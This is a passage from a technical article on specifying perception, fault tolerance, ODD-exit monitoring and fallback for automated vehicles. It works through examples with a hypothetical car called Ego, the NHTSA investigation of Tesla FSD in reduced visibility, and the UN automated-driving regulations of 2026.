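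*AFarePart* flips the lowest bits of weights stored as 8-bit integers, so it tests only mild faults. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) instead searches for the most harmful bits and the most dangerous moments in a simulated drive, then flips two bits at once. The results included unwanted acceleration, lane departures and collisions. Neither experiment estimates how often a random fault would cause harm.

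Testing every bit is impractical, so testers have to sample. A network with ten million 8-bit weights has 80 million bits, and at 10 milliseconds per run, flipping each one on a single frame would take nine days. If 299 randomly chosen flips cause no harm, testers can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the bits would cause harm if flipped, but that could still be nearly 800,000 bits.

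The standard defence against flipped bits is an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The code in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but needs additional memory. Such a code cannot correct the two-bit faults in the driving experiment, but it can detect them. The component could then report a loss of perception, reload the weights from a protected copy and resume.

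A memory code does not protect calculations in the processor. Designers can check these by repeating them on separate hardware and comparing the results, which roughly doubles the amount of computation.

A less resource-intensive option is to monitor the network's output for signs of corruption. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) adds a small network to detect misclassifications caused by corrupted weights. This network detected single errors with over 90% accuracy across five combinations of data set and image classifier. In a car, the detector's false-alarm rate would matter at least as much.

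### Failures that nobody injected

Training for some failures may help with others. The only failure in Grace-BEV's training was the complete loss of a sensor, yet it scored twice as high as the original detector when the lidar's view was narrowed. Dropout alone does not explain this improvement, because plain dropout lowered the score.

Zhang and colleagues also varied which sensor they dropped while keeping the design the same:

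| Sensor dropped in training | Score with cameras lost | Score with lidar lost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 60.8 | 5.2 |
| Lidar only | 34.8 | 32.0 |
| Each equally often | 63.6 | 32.8 |

Training for the loss of one sensor gave little protection against the loss of the other. Engineers also cannot rely on intuition to judge which failures are similar. In the experiment by Agnihotri and colleagues, synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

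A team can measure transfer by leaving one defined failure out of the training data, testing the detector on it, and repeating this for each failure on the list. Consistently good results are a reason to expect some tolerance of similar failures, but they do not establish tolerance in general. FADE's 24 faults are not a random sample of the failures that cars encounter. Engineers chose them because they could imagine them and knew how to imitate them, and the failures they overlooked may be quite different. Even if the faults were a random sample and a detector passed all 24, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than 12% of the failures that cars encounter.

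Passing the tests for every failure on the list is enough to satisfy RQ3, but the vehicle-level safety case cannot treat the result as evidence about undefined failures. The camera framework of Shahbeigi and colleagues uses targeted experiments or simulation to study factors whose effect on the image is not known in advance. A new kind of fault from a workshop or an accident report could be studied the same way and then added to the list as a defined failure with its own severity limit.

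## Detecting when conditions or failures exceed the specification

The three-part split leaves the vehicle to handle situations outside the ODD and failures beyond the listed limits. This works only if some part of the system detects them in time to respond. If Ego drives into fog thicker than its ODD allows and nothing detects it, the decision component will keep assuming that the crossing is clear whenever the list of pedestrians is empty.

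A rough formula gives the required detection performance. If a car leaves its specification λ times an hour, its monitors miss a share m of these departures, and a missed departure causes a serious accident with probability h, then missed departures cause λ × m × h serious accidents an hour. With one departure per 100 hours, an h of 1 in 1,000 and a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the monitors may miss at most one departure in 1,000. Narrowing the ODD increases λ because the car leaves it more often. A manufacturer that excludes heavy rain to make RQ2 easier therefore depends more on its rain monitor.

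### What the perception component has to report

The vehicle can check whether its speed and location are within the specification, but it can detect other departures only from the sensor data. The perception component therefore has to report its health, its uncertainty and its current detection range.

Health means whether the sensors, computer and software are within the severity limits of the failure-tolerance requirements. RQ3b and RQ3c already require such reports for a worn lens and for missing frames.

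A perception model's uncertainty is hard to report reliably. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* warns that changing conditions can produce wrong predictions with high confidence and correct ones with low confidence. When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no bounding box and therefore no confidence value for that pedestrian.

The current range is the distance within which the component meets RQ1 at that moment. The vehicle can convert this range into a safe speed. With the delay and braking rate assumed for Ego, a range of 40 metres allows 52 km/h, 30 metres allows 42 km/h and 20 metres allows 31 km/h. But on an empty road, the vehicle cannot tell from the image how far away it would have detected a pedestrian. One way to estimate the range is to use objects whose positions are known. If the map shows a sign that the detector normally finds at 60 metres, and today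 it finds the sign only at 35 metres, the range has probably fallen. The range for a person in a dark coat may be even shorter than 35 metres.

### Outside the ODD, unlike the training data, wrongly perceived

A situation can be outside the ODD, unlike the training data or wrongly perceived, and none of these implies the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a University of York review, illustrates the differences with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images of it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of how its developers tuned the training.

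The table applies the same distinctions to Ego.

| Situation | Outside the ODD | Unlike the training data | Wrongly perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego drives at 70 km/h on a clear day | Yes | No | No |
| A pedestrian carries an umbrella, which no training image shows, and the detector finds them anyway | No | Yes | No |
| The detector misses a dark coat against a hedge, although the training data contain many such scenes | No | No | Yes |
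| The detector misses a child in permitted fog after training without fog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Falling snow, which the ODD and the training data both exclude, hides a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the detector works perfectly, but Ego needs 63 metres to stop and RQ1 requires detection only at 50 metres. No analysis of the images would reveal this problem. In the third row, a comparison with the training data would show nothing unusual.

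Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" broadly enough to cover all of these cases, and they describe recognising an exit from the ODD as the job of out-of-distribution detection. The broad term is convenient for a review, but in a specification it could hide the need for several monitors. (The usual abbreviation, OOD, is also easy to confuse with ODD.)

### Checks of declared attributes

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the ODD.

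| Attribute | Source of the measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel sensors | Few |
| Road type and area | Satellite position and map | Roadworks and outdated maps |
| Light | Clock and light sensor | Tunnels, and glare that reaches only the camera |
| Rain | Sensor on the windscreen | Measures water on the glass, not in the air |
| Fog | Camera, lidar or weather service | Depends on perception, or on a distant weather station |

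Map checks give advance warning. If the permitted area ends in two kilometres, Ego has two minutes to prepare at 60 km/h. Fog checks are much weaker because they rely on the camera, which fog impairs.

The monitor's alarm threshold needs a margin for measurement error. Suppose the ODD requires a visibility of at least 100 metres and the sensor can be wrong by up to 20% in either direction. When the true visibility is 100 metres, the sensor may read 120, so the monitor has to raise an alarm at any reading of 120 or below. But a true visibility of 150 metres can produce the same reading, so the car may withdraw needlessly whenever visibility is between 100 and 150 metres.

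Separate limits on each condition also cannot exclude combinations, such as a speed that is safe in clear air but not in fog. The data-derived ODD of Christensen and colleagues can exclude them, because its affinity combines all the measured conditions. If the method is used as a monitor, the share of genuine ODD conditions it may wrongly exclude becomes a limit on false alarms. A share of 10% may be acceptable when engineers review an ODD, but a car that withdrew in a tenth of permitted conditions would be of little use. This share does not limit missed departures from the ODD, because the method may still accept conditions outside the ODD that are missing from its data.

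### Rules learned from the detector's mistakes

The 2025 fuzzy-rule monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also uses conditions such as weather and time of day, but it learns which of them make the detector unreliable. Developers run the detector on labelled images and record whether each output was correct. They also record the weather, type of scene, time of day and image quality. The algorithm then groups similar conditions into "dataclouds", each with a typical example, such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. A condition o belongs to a cloud with centre p and spread σ to the degree

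μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²)

This is 1 at the centre, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.1 at 3σ. Each cloud has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be right or wrong. The algorithm creates a new cloud when new data fit no existing one, and merges or removes clouds that contribute little to the predictions.

Before deployment, engineers can read the rules and use the clouds with few mistakes as a list of conditions in which the detector is reliable. During driving, the monitor applies the same rules to warn of conditions in which the detector is probably unreliable. The method needs no access to the network's neurons, so developers can update the rules whenever they retrain the detector. In a benchmark on recordings of real driving, the monitor improved safety more than existing run-time monitors did, and the car could still complete its journeys.

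The list of reliable conditions needs better statistics, because the paper's margin of error fails for the clouds that look safest. For a misperception rate γ in a cloud of n images, the margin is proportional to √(γ(1 − γ)/n). This gives a margin of zero for a cloud of 20 images with no mistakes, although 20 successes out of 20 support only an upper limit of 14% on γ.

The rules also cover only recorded conditions. If a pedestrian wore an unusual costume on a city street on a clear day, the monitor would classify the scene as trusted and give no warning.

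### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection estimates how much an input differs from the training data. Developers choose what to compare, such as the image itself or the network's internal activity. They then build a description of the training data and set a threshold. The monitor scores each new input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. In SMIRK's anomaly detector, the score is the reconstruction error. Methods based on internal activity detect patterns of neuron activation that did not occur in training. Developers have to refit these methods whenever they retrain the network.

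The threshold has to suit the frame rate. If it accepts 99% of ordinary frames, a monitor checking 30 frames a second will raise a false alarm about every three seconds. Monitors therefore usually need to combine scores over time, which reduces isolated false alarms but delays detection.

The same alarm can have different causes. Hodge and colleagues describe a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and correct labels, p(y|x), stays the same. They list three kinds of cause: faults in the system, such as a blurred camera or a vibrating mount; changes in the environment, such as more rain or fog than the designers expected; and training data that did not represent the domain. Under the three-part split, these causes have different consequences. A blurred camera may be a defined failure, which the detector has to tolerate, and excessive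 fog is an ODD exit. If the training data lacked a permitted situation, RQ2 still applies. A car that withdraws whenever it meets that situation effectively has a narrower ODD than the declared one.

Most of these monitors are learned, so they need their own data, tests and safety argument. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural detectors from their method because, they argue, such a detector would require another ODD. Hodge and colleagues consider out-of-distribution detection useful throughout development as well as on the road, for example as an acceptance criterion for software. Using it in development is less risky because engineers have time to examine each alarm.

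### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines an Anomaly Monitor of this kind with a Function Monitor, which checks whether several perception models running in parallel agree on each object's class, distance and dimensions. It compares only objects in the "Safe Zone", an area around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. If the models differ by more than a tolerance derived from the hazard analysis, the Function Monitor raises a flag, and the system is meant to exclude the inconsistent model. An alarm from the Anomaly Monitor is meant to switch the car to a simpler perception path, which groups lidar points and classifies each group by shape and size without machine learning.

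The researchers tested each monitor separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, using one staged scenario for each. In the first, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model reported a truck, while the lidar model recognised no vehicle. The Function Monitor flagged the disagreement when the box entered the Safe Zone, and the car made an emergency stop. In the second, a person lay on the road in a posture missing from the training data. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the person, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the system on the recording, the perception model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

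These tests show that the monitors can work on a real car, but they provide no error rates. In the second phase, the researchers tested the system on the same scene they had just used to retrain it, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle other people lying on other roads. The researchers did not test the switch to the simpler perception path. The abstract's phrase "extensive vehicle testing" overstates this evidence, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers call their evaluation initial and qualitative.

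The design also has two problems that a larger test would have to address. Aslam and colleagues require a majority of the models to confirm each object before passing it on. With two models, as in the test, neither can outvote the other, so the monitor can detect a disagreement but not resolve it. With three models that each independently miss 10% of pedestrians, a majority vote misses 2.8%, whereas all three models miss only 0.1%. A pedestrian detected by only one model should therefore count as a possible hazard.

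Models can also agree and still be wrong. In the earlier fog example, a camera and a lidar each miss 20% of pedestrians, independently within the fog. Exactly one misses the pedestrian in 32% of encounters, which a comparison can flag. Both miss in another 4%, and the Function Monitor then has no disagreement to detect.

The system records data whenever a monitor raises a flag. This efficiently collects unusual scenes for training, but the recordings contain no events that both monitors missed. Developers therefore also need recordings from randomly chosen times to estimate the missed-detection rate.

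### Hardware and sensor diagnostics

Diagnostics check whether the equipment works, regardless of the scene. A timer can detect that no frame has arrived for 100 milliseconds, as RQ3c requires. A frame counter can reveal a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture on schedule. Error-correcting memory reports bit errors it cannot correct, and temperature and voltage sensors may give warning before a component fails. These checks cause few false alarms because each measures a quantity with a known correct value.

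Self-tests are less effective when each part works but the parts are incompatible. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a software module that uses Celsius in a system designed for Fahrenheit. A mild 20 °C would register as 20 °F, or −7 °C, and might trigger an ice warning. Comparison with a second thermometer would detect the error, but a self-test of either thermometer would not.

Lens wear is difficult to detect while driving because RQ3b defines it by the loss of contrast on a test chart, and there is no chart on the road. Fog also lowers contrast, so the monitor has to distinguish it from wear. The effect of fog increases with distance and disappears when the weather clears. Scratches stay in the same part of every image and reduce contrast equally for near and far objects. Because wear develops over months, the monitor can average over many journeys before it reports a contrast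 loss of more than 10%. A stone that cracks the lens can cause the same loss instantly, so the specification needs a separate, much shorter deadline for reporting sudden damage.

### A monitor requirement

A requirement for a monitor needs at least a missed-detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a maximum delay. For Ego's fog limit, it might read as follows (the figures are illustrative):

- MR1: When visibility falls below 100 metres while Ego is driving itself, the component shall report this within 3 seconds in at least 99% of events. In permitted conditions, it shall make at most one false report per 1,000 hours of driving. The evidence shall support both figures with 95% confidence.

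The monitor's allowable delay depends on how quickly conditions deteriorate. Suppose visibility at the edge of a fog bank falls from 100 to 50 metres over 150 metres of road. Ego covers this distance in 9 seconds at 60 km/h, and beyond that point it can no longer detect a pedestrian at 50 metres. If the vehicle needs 6 seconds to respond, the monitor has 3 seconds to report the change. If visibility falls the same amount over only 75 metres, Ego has 4.5 seconds, so even an instant report would be too late. The designers would then have to raise the visibility limit, reduce the speed or use weather data to give earlier warning.

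A late report has to count as a missed detection. Otherwise a monitor that always reports fog after ten seconds would score 100%. The requirement must also define an event, because visibility that fluctuates around 100 metres could cross the limit dozens of times in a few minutes. One option is to start a new event only after visibility has stayed above 120 metres for a minute. The sensor in the earlier example may give an alarm at any visibility up to 150 metres, so the team has to decide whether alarms between 100 and 150 metres count as false.

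The two error rates have to appear together, because a team can lower either one by moving the threshold. Suppose an out-of-distribution score is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 inside the domain and 3 outside it.

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed-detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% |

A supplier could advertise the monitor in the last row as 99.9% free of false alarms, although it misses more than half of all departures.

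To support MR1's limit on missed detections, testers need 299 independent fog events without a miss. Natural events are too rare for this, so most will have to come from test tracks or validated simulation. The limit on false alarms requires about 3,000 hours of driving inside the ODD without a false report. These hours must include low sun, spray and other conditions that resemble fog.

### Why most alarms may be needless

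Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real departures are rare. Suppose a monitor makes one decision per minute. It detects 99% of departures and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the minutes without one. If a departure occurs in one minute out of 10,000, a million minutes of driving contain 100 departures, of which the monitor detects 99. The other 999,900 minutes produce about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

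99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

So about ten out of eleven withdrawals are needless, and the car makes one every 17 hours or so. The result depends heavily on how common departures are:

| Minutes with a departure | Genuine alarms per million minutes | False alarms per million minutes | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
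| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

A test set in which half the examples are departures would hide this problem, since 99.9% of the alarms in it would be genuine. MR1's limit of one false report per 1,000 hours is about one-sixtieth of the rate in this example. At that limit, with a departure in one minute out of 10,000, about 86% of the alarms would be genuine.

Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms. If two monitors with these error rates made independent errors, they would both give a false alarm in one minute in a million, while the share of missed departures would rise from 1% to 2%. But low sun can cause false alarms in both at once, so the real improvement would be smaller. Requiring agreement also makes sense only for monitors that detect the same kind of departure. An image monitor, for example, cannot detect that Ego is driving too fast. Monitors for different kinds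 of departure must each be able to raise an alarm alone, so their false alarms add up. Three of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each would together produce about 3,000 false alarms in a million minutes.

### The Tesla visibility investigation

The US road-safety regulator NHTSA is investigating a monitor of this kind in more than three million Tesla cars. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is a driver assistance system, which NHTSA describes as partial automation (SAE Level 2). Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times, so the driver is already responsible when the cameras' view degrades. In an automated vehicle, there may be nobody watching the road, so failing to detect that conditions exceed the specification would be more dangerous.

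Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out the radar in its cars and introduced software to detect when camera performance degrades. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By the end of the evaluation, NHTSA had focused on the failure to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver.

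NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

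On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will also examine six more recent incidents. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage typically precedes a recall. NHTSA has expressed concerns about the monitor but has not yet made a final finding of a defect.

Nine crashes show that the monitor can fail, but its missed-detection rate cannot be calculated from them because nobody has published how often it warned drivers in time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the agency believes that some may be missing from the count.

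In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for many of the figures that a monitor requirement would contain:

| Subject | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Error rates | True and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds |
| Delay | Times from when the obstruction comes into view to its recognition, from detection to alert, and from alert to disengagement |
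| Range | Greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| Known gaps | Conditions of reduced visibility that the system cannot recognise |
| Trade-offs | Effects on missed detections of any changes made to reduce false alarms |

NHTSA counts only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that wipers may handle ordinary rain and headlights may handle darkness. The earlier rule for lens cleaners is similar.

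The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert the driver overlooks is no more useful than a missed detection, so for driver assistance the measured delay should end only when the driver responds. Drivers may see the fog, but they cannot tell how much it impairs the cameras. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

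The question about trade-offs matters because Tesla has also faced complaints about needless braking. On the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed a separate investigation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That result suggests a manufacturer could accept some more false alarms to reduce missed detections, at least where the response is brief and a driver can override it, but it provides little evidence about driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane.

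Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the question on false alarms and trade-offs to 23 September. News reports up to early December mention neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

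## Specifying fallback and handover

Once a monitor reports that Ego has left its specification, the vehicle can continue under tighter limits, hand over to a driver, stop in its lane, or move to a safer place and stop. Under RQ1 to RQ3, the vehicle's designers choose among these responses. The perception component is still needed during the response, since each one takes several seconds and even a car that is stopping must detect what is in front of it.

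### Matching the response to the event

The right response depends on how much warning the vehicle has, how much it can still perceive and whether a driver is ready.

| Event | Driver ready to take over | No driver |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exit, such as the end of the mapped area | Hand over before the boundary, or stop before it if the driver does not respond | Choose another route, or park before the boundary |
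| Sudden exit, such as a fog bank | Slow down at once, then hand over | Slow down at once, then drive to a safe stopping place if the detection range allows |
| Tolerable failure, such as the lens wear in RQ3b | Continue in a restricted domain and inform the driver | Continue in a restricted domain, for example to a depot |
| Severe failure, such as the loss of all forward perception | Start stopping at once, and let the driver take over at any point | Stop in lane, or at the roadside if the remaining sensors cover the way there |

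Stopping in lane is the quickest response and needs the least perception, but it leaves the car as an obstacle in the road. If a car stops on a motorway in fog when visibility is 100 metres, the next driver may arrive at 31 m/s. With the delay and braking rate assumed for Ego, that driver needs 133 metres to stop and would hit the stationary car at about 69 km/h. Moving to the roadside avoids this, but takes longer and requires a view to the side and rear.

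A vehicle that can hand over to a driver still needs its other fallback options, because the driver may be asleep or slow to respond. In a driverless car, a remote operator can play a similar role. The Connected Dependability Cage of Aslam and colleagues includes a control centre whose staff can change the vehicle's driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive it remotely or send someone to it. The ODD table for Ego's detector could leave out connectivity, but if a vehicle's fallback depends on a remote operator, its ODD table must include connectivity, and the vehicle needs a response for when the connection drops.

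### Continuing in a restricted domain

Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) proposed restricted operation in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. The vehicle keeps a representation of its ODD while driving and shrinks it to match what the system can still do. After a failure, it may continue as long as it stays inside the smaller domain. They implemented the design to show that it is workable.

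Speed is the easiest restriction to calculate. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

where d is the detection range, t the delay and a the braking rate. If the range falls from 50 to 30 metres, with t = 1.5 s and a = 5.56 m/s², then

v = −8.3 + √(69 + 333) ≈ 11.7 m/s

or about 42 km/h, down from 60. The range falls by 40% but the speed by only 30%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

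Ego also needs time to reach the new speed. Slowing from 60 to 42 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and 35 metres. If Ego is still doing 60 km/h when a pedestrian becomes detectable at 30 metres, it covers 25 metres before the brakes act and hits the person at about 54 km/h. A requirement for restricted operation must therefore specify both the lower speed and a deadline for reaching it. After a sudden loss of range, meeting that deadline may justify harder braking.

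Other failures call for other restrictions. A car that has lost a side radar might have to stay in its lane. These restrictions can be written in advance as PODs, each linked to a failure on the list. Restricted operation isn't available if the car is outside the smaller domain when the failure happens. On a motorway, for instance, a car slowed to 42 km/h may risk being hit from behind.

The specification should also limit how long restricted operation can last. Suppose a second failure that the car cannot tolerate occurs once in 10,000 hours. The chance of it happening is 0.01% during an hour's drive to a workshop, but 0.3% over 30 hours of commuting with the first failure unrepaired. Without a time limit, an owner could put off the repair for months.

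### The handover budget

A handover must give the driver enough time to respond. The ten-second rule usually comes from UN Regulation No. 157, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. The warning must escalate within four seconds. After a severe failure of the system or vehicle, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

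The next table gives the distances for Ego and for the car in the lane-centring study, assuming that each keeps its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal upper limit for the manoeuvre in Regulation 157.

| | Ego at 60 km/h | Lane-centring car at 31 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds for the driver | 167 m | 310 m |
| Stopping if the driver does not respond | 35 m | 120 m |
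| Total | 201 m | 430 m |
| Range needed to stop for an obstacle | 50 m | 133 m |

Sensors that reach just far enough for a car to stop therefore cover less than half of the road it will travel during a handover. Since its 2022 amendment, Regulation 157 has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h with a forward detection range of at least 150 metres, although a car at that speed travels 361 metres in ten seconds. The system cannot respond to an obstacle that has just come into view by handing over to the driver. It has to keep driving, and braking for whatever appears, until the driver has control.

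For a planned exit, the car can use its map to request a takeover far enough ahead. Regulation 157 requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before the planned event if nobody responds, so the lane-centring car would have to make it at least 430 metres before the boundary.

A sudden exit gives no such notice, so the system can make the request only when it detects the problem. In the earlier example of a fog bank, visibility falls from 100 to 50 metres over 150 metres of road, and Ego has 6 seconds left when the monitor reports it, which is too little for the ten-second handover. If Ego slows to 42 km/h at 2 m/s² as soon as it receives the report, and the fog keeps thickening at the same rate, visibility takes 13 seconds to fall to the 30 metres that Ego needs at the lower speed. That is enough time for the handover.

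### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Ten seconds seems generous compared with average take-over times. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, whose mean take-over times averaged about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or similar device, and faster when the situation was urgent.

The spread of takeover times matters more than the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph (31 m/s) when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a car at that speed travels about 800 metres in the longest of those times. Some of these drivers might have responded faster in an emergency, so they did not necessarily need that long. But a planned exit would also produce a non-urgent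 request, and drivers can take much more than ten seconds to respond to one.

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers decided sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over. At 31 m/s, a car travels about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds. A driver who touches the wheel within ten seconds meets the deadline but may not be ready for a difficult bend or a patch of fog.

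A handover requirement should therefore limit the share of drivers who are not in adequate control by a stated time. As with pedestrian encounters, supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 successes without a failure, and here each success must come from a different driver. Testing one person repeatedly would make the results look better than they should, because Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that people respond faster when they have taken over earlier in the same experiment.

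The system also has to judge whether the driver is available. The draft UN rules required it to assess whether the person is "awake" and "correctly seated", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry body that supports the principle but wants clearer definitions. Someone watching a film could meet both conditions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that summarises vehicle-regulation documents, lists proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) that would also require the driver to be in a position to operate the controls, to look at the areas relevant to driving, and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. Under these proposals, the system would give up control gradually and could take some of it back if the car's response became unsafe. Gradual transfer would fit the finding about unstable steering,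 provided that perception is still good enough to tell when the driver needs help.

### What perception must still deliver

After a complete loss of perception, a fallback can rely only on what the sensors detected before they failed. Suppose Ego's only forward sensor fails at 60 km/h, just after confirming that the next 50 metres are clear. RQ3c allows the component 0.15 seconds to report the loss. If the brakes take another half-second to act and then slow the car at 5.56 m/s², Ego stops after 36 metres, within the distance confirmed clear. At 2 m/s² it would need 80 metres, including 30 metres that the sensor had not confirmed clear.

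Even the hard stop takes 3.7 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s to cover 5 metres and step off the pavement into Ego's path. A blind stop is defensible as a last resort, but relying on it means accepting that risk each time the sensor fails. A second forward sensor reduces the risk and lets Ego brake more gently, which also helps the traffic behind.

The second sensor does not have to do everything the first one did, because during a stop, detecting an obstacle matters more than identifying it. The lidar backup path of Aslam and colleagues represents vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as cylinders. An upright cylinder would probably fail to match the person lying on the road in their own test scene. Because unfamiliar objects trigger the switch to the backup path, that path will often face objects with unusual shapes. It should treat any solid object in the car's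 way as an obstacle, whether or not the object fits a category.

To move to the roadside, the component must also find the edge of the road and a free space large enough for the car, and check for cyclists alongside and traffic behind. Checking for traffic behind is harder if the car has already slowed, because it must detect approaching vehicles from farther away. Suppose a car changes lanes at 31 m/s while a vehicle in the next lane approaches from behind at 36 m/s (130 km/h). If the approaching driver reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of 12 metres is just enough to avoid a collision. If the car has already slowed to 20 m/s, the gap must be 67 metres. A car with a short rearward detection range may therefore need to change lanes before it slows, or stay in its lane.

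For Ego, the requirements might read as follows (the figures are illustrative):

- FR1, path ahead: From the moment the vehicle starts a fallback until it is stationary or a driver has control, the component shall detect any obstacle in Ego's path, of whatever kind, early enough for Ego to stop at its current speed. It shall do so in at least 99.9% of encounters.
- FR2, after a failure: The component shall meet FR1 after the loss of any one sensor or computer on the list of defined failures.
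- FR3, moving sideways: Before Ego leaves its lane, the component shall confirm that the space it will enter is free and that no vehicle behind is too close. If it cannot, it shall report this, and Ego shall stop in lane.

FR1 sets a range that shrinks as the car slows, from 50 metres at 60 km/h to 30 metres at 42 km/h and 19 metres at 30 km/h. A short-range backup sensor can therefore take over partway through a stop. FR2 prohibits the backup from sharing a power supply with the main sensor, since a power fault would then disable both.

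Whether 99.9% is enough depends on how often the car needs a fallback. If the car leaves its specification once in 100 hours, and one fallback in 100 has an obstacle in the car's path, then FR1 permits one missed obstacle in ten million hours. That is ten times the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour in the lane-centring study, although not every miss would cause a serious accident. Demonstrating 99.9% with 95% confidence already takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. It may be easier to make departures rarer, by widening the ODD or tolerating more failures, than to prove a stricter limit.

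### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two regulations that set the same technical requirements for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for the GTR, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

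Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It could take effect at the end of January 2027. GTR 26 binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot do so notifies the forum in writing and gives its reasons.

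The structure of the draft UN rules resembles the three-part split. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft, describes requirements for "nominal, critical, and failure situations" and for safe management of ODD boundaries. Nominal and critical situations inside the ODD correspond roughly to RQ2, and failure situations to RQ3, although the UN rules apply to the whole driving system, not only to perception. The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state that a fallback aims for, where other rules use "minimal risk condition".

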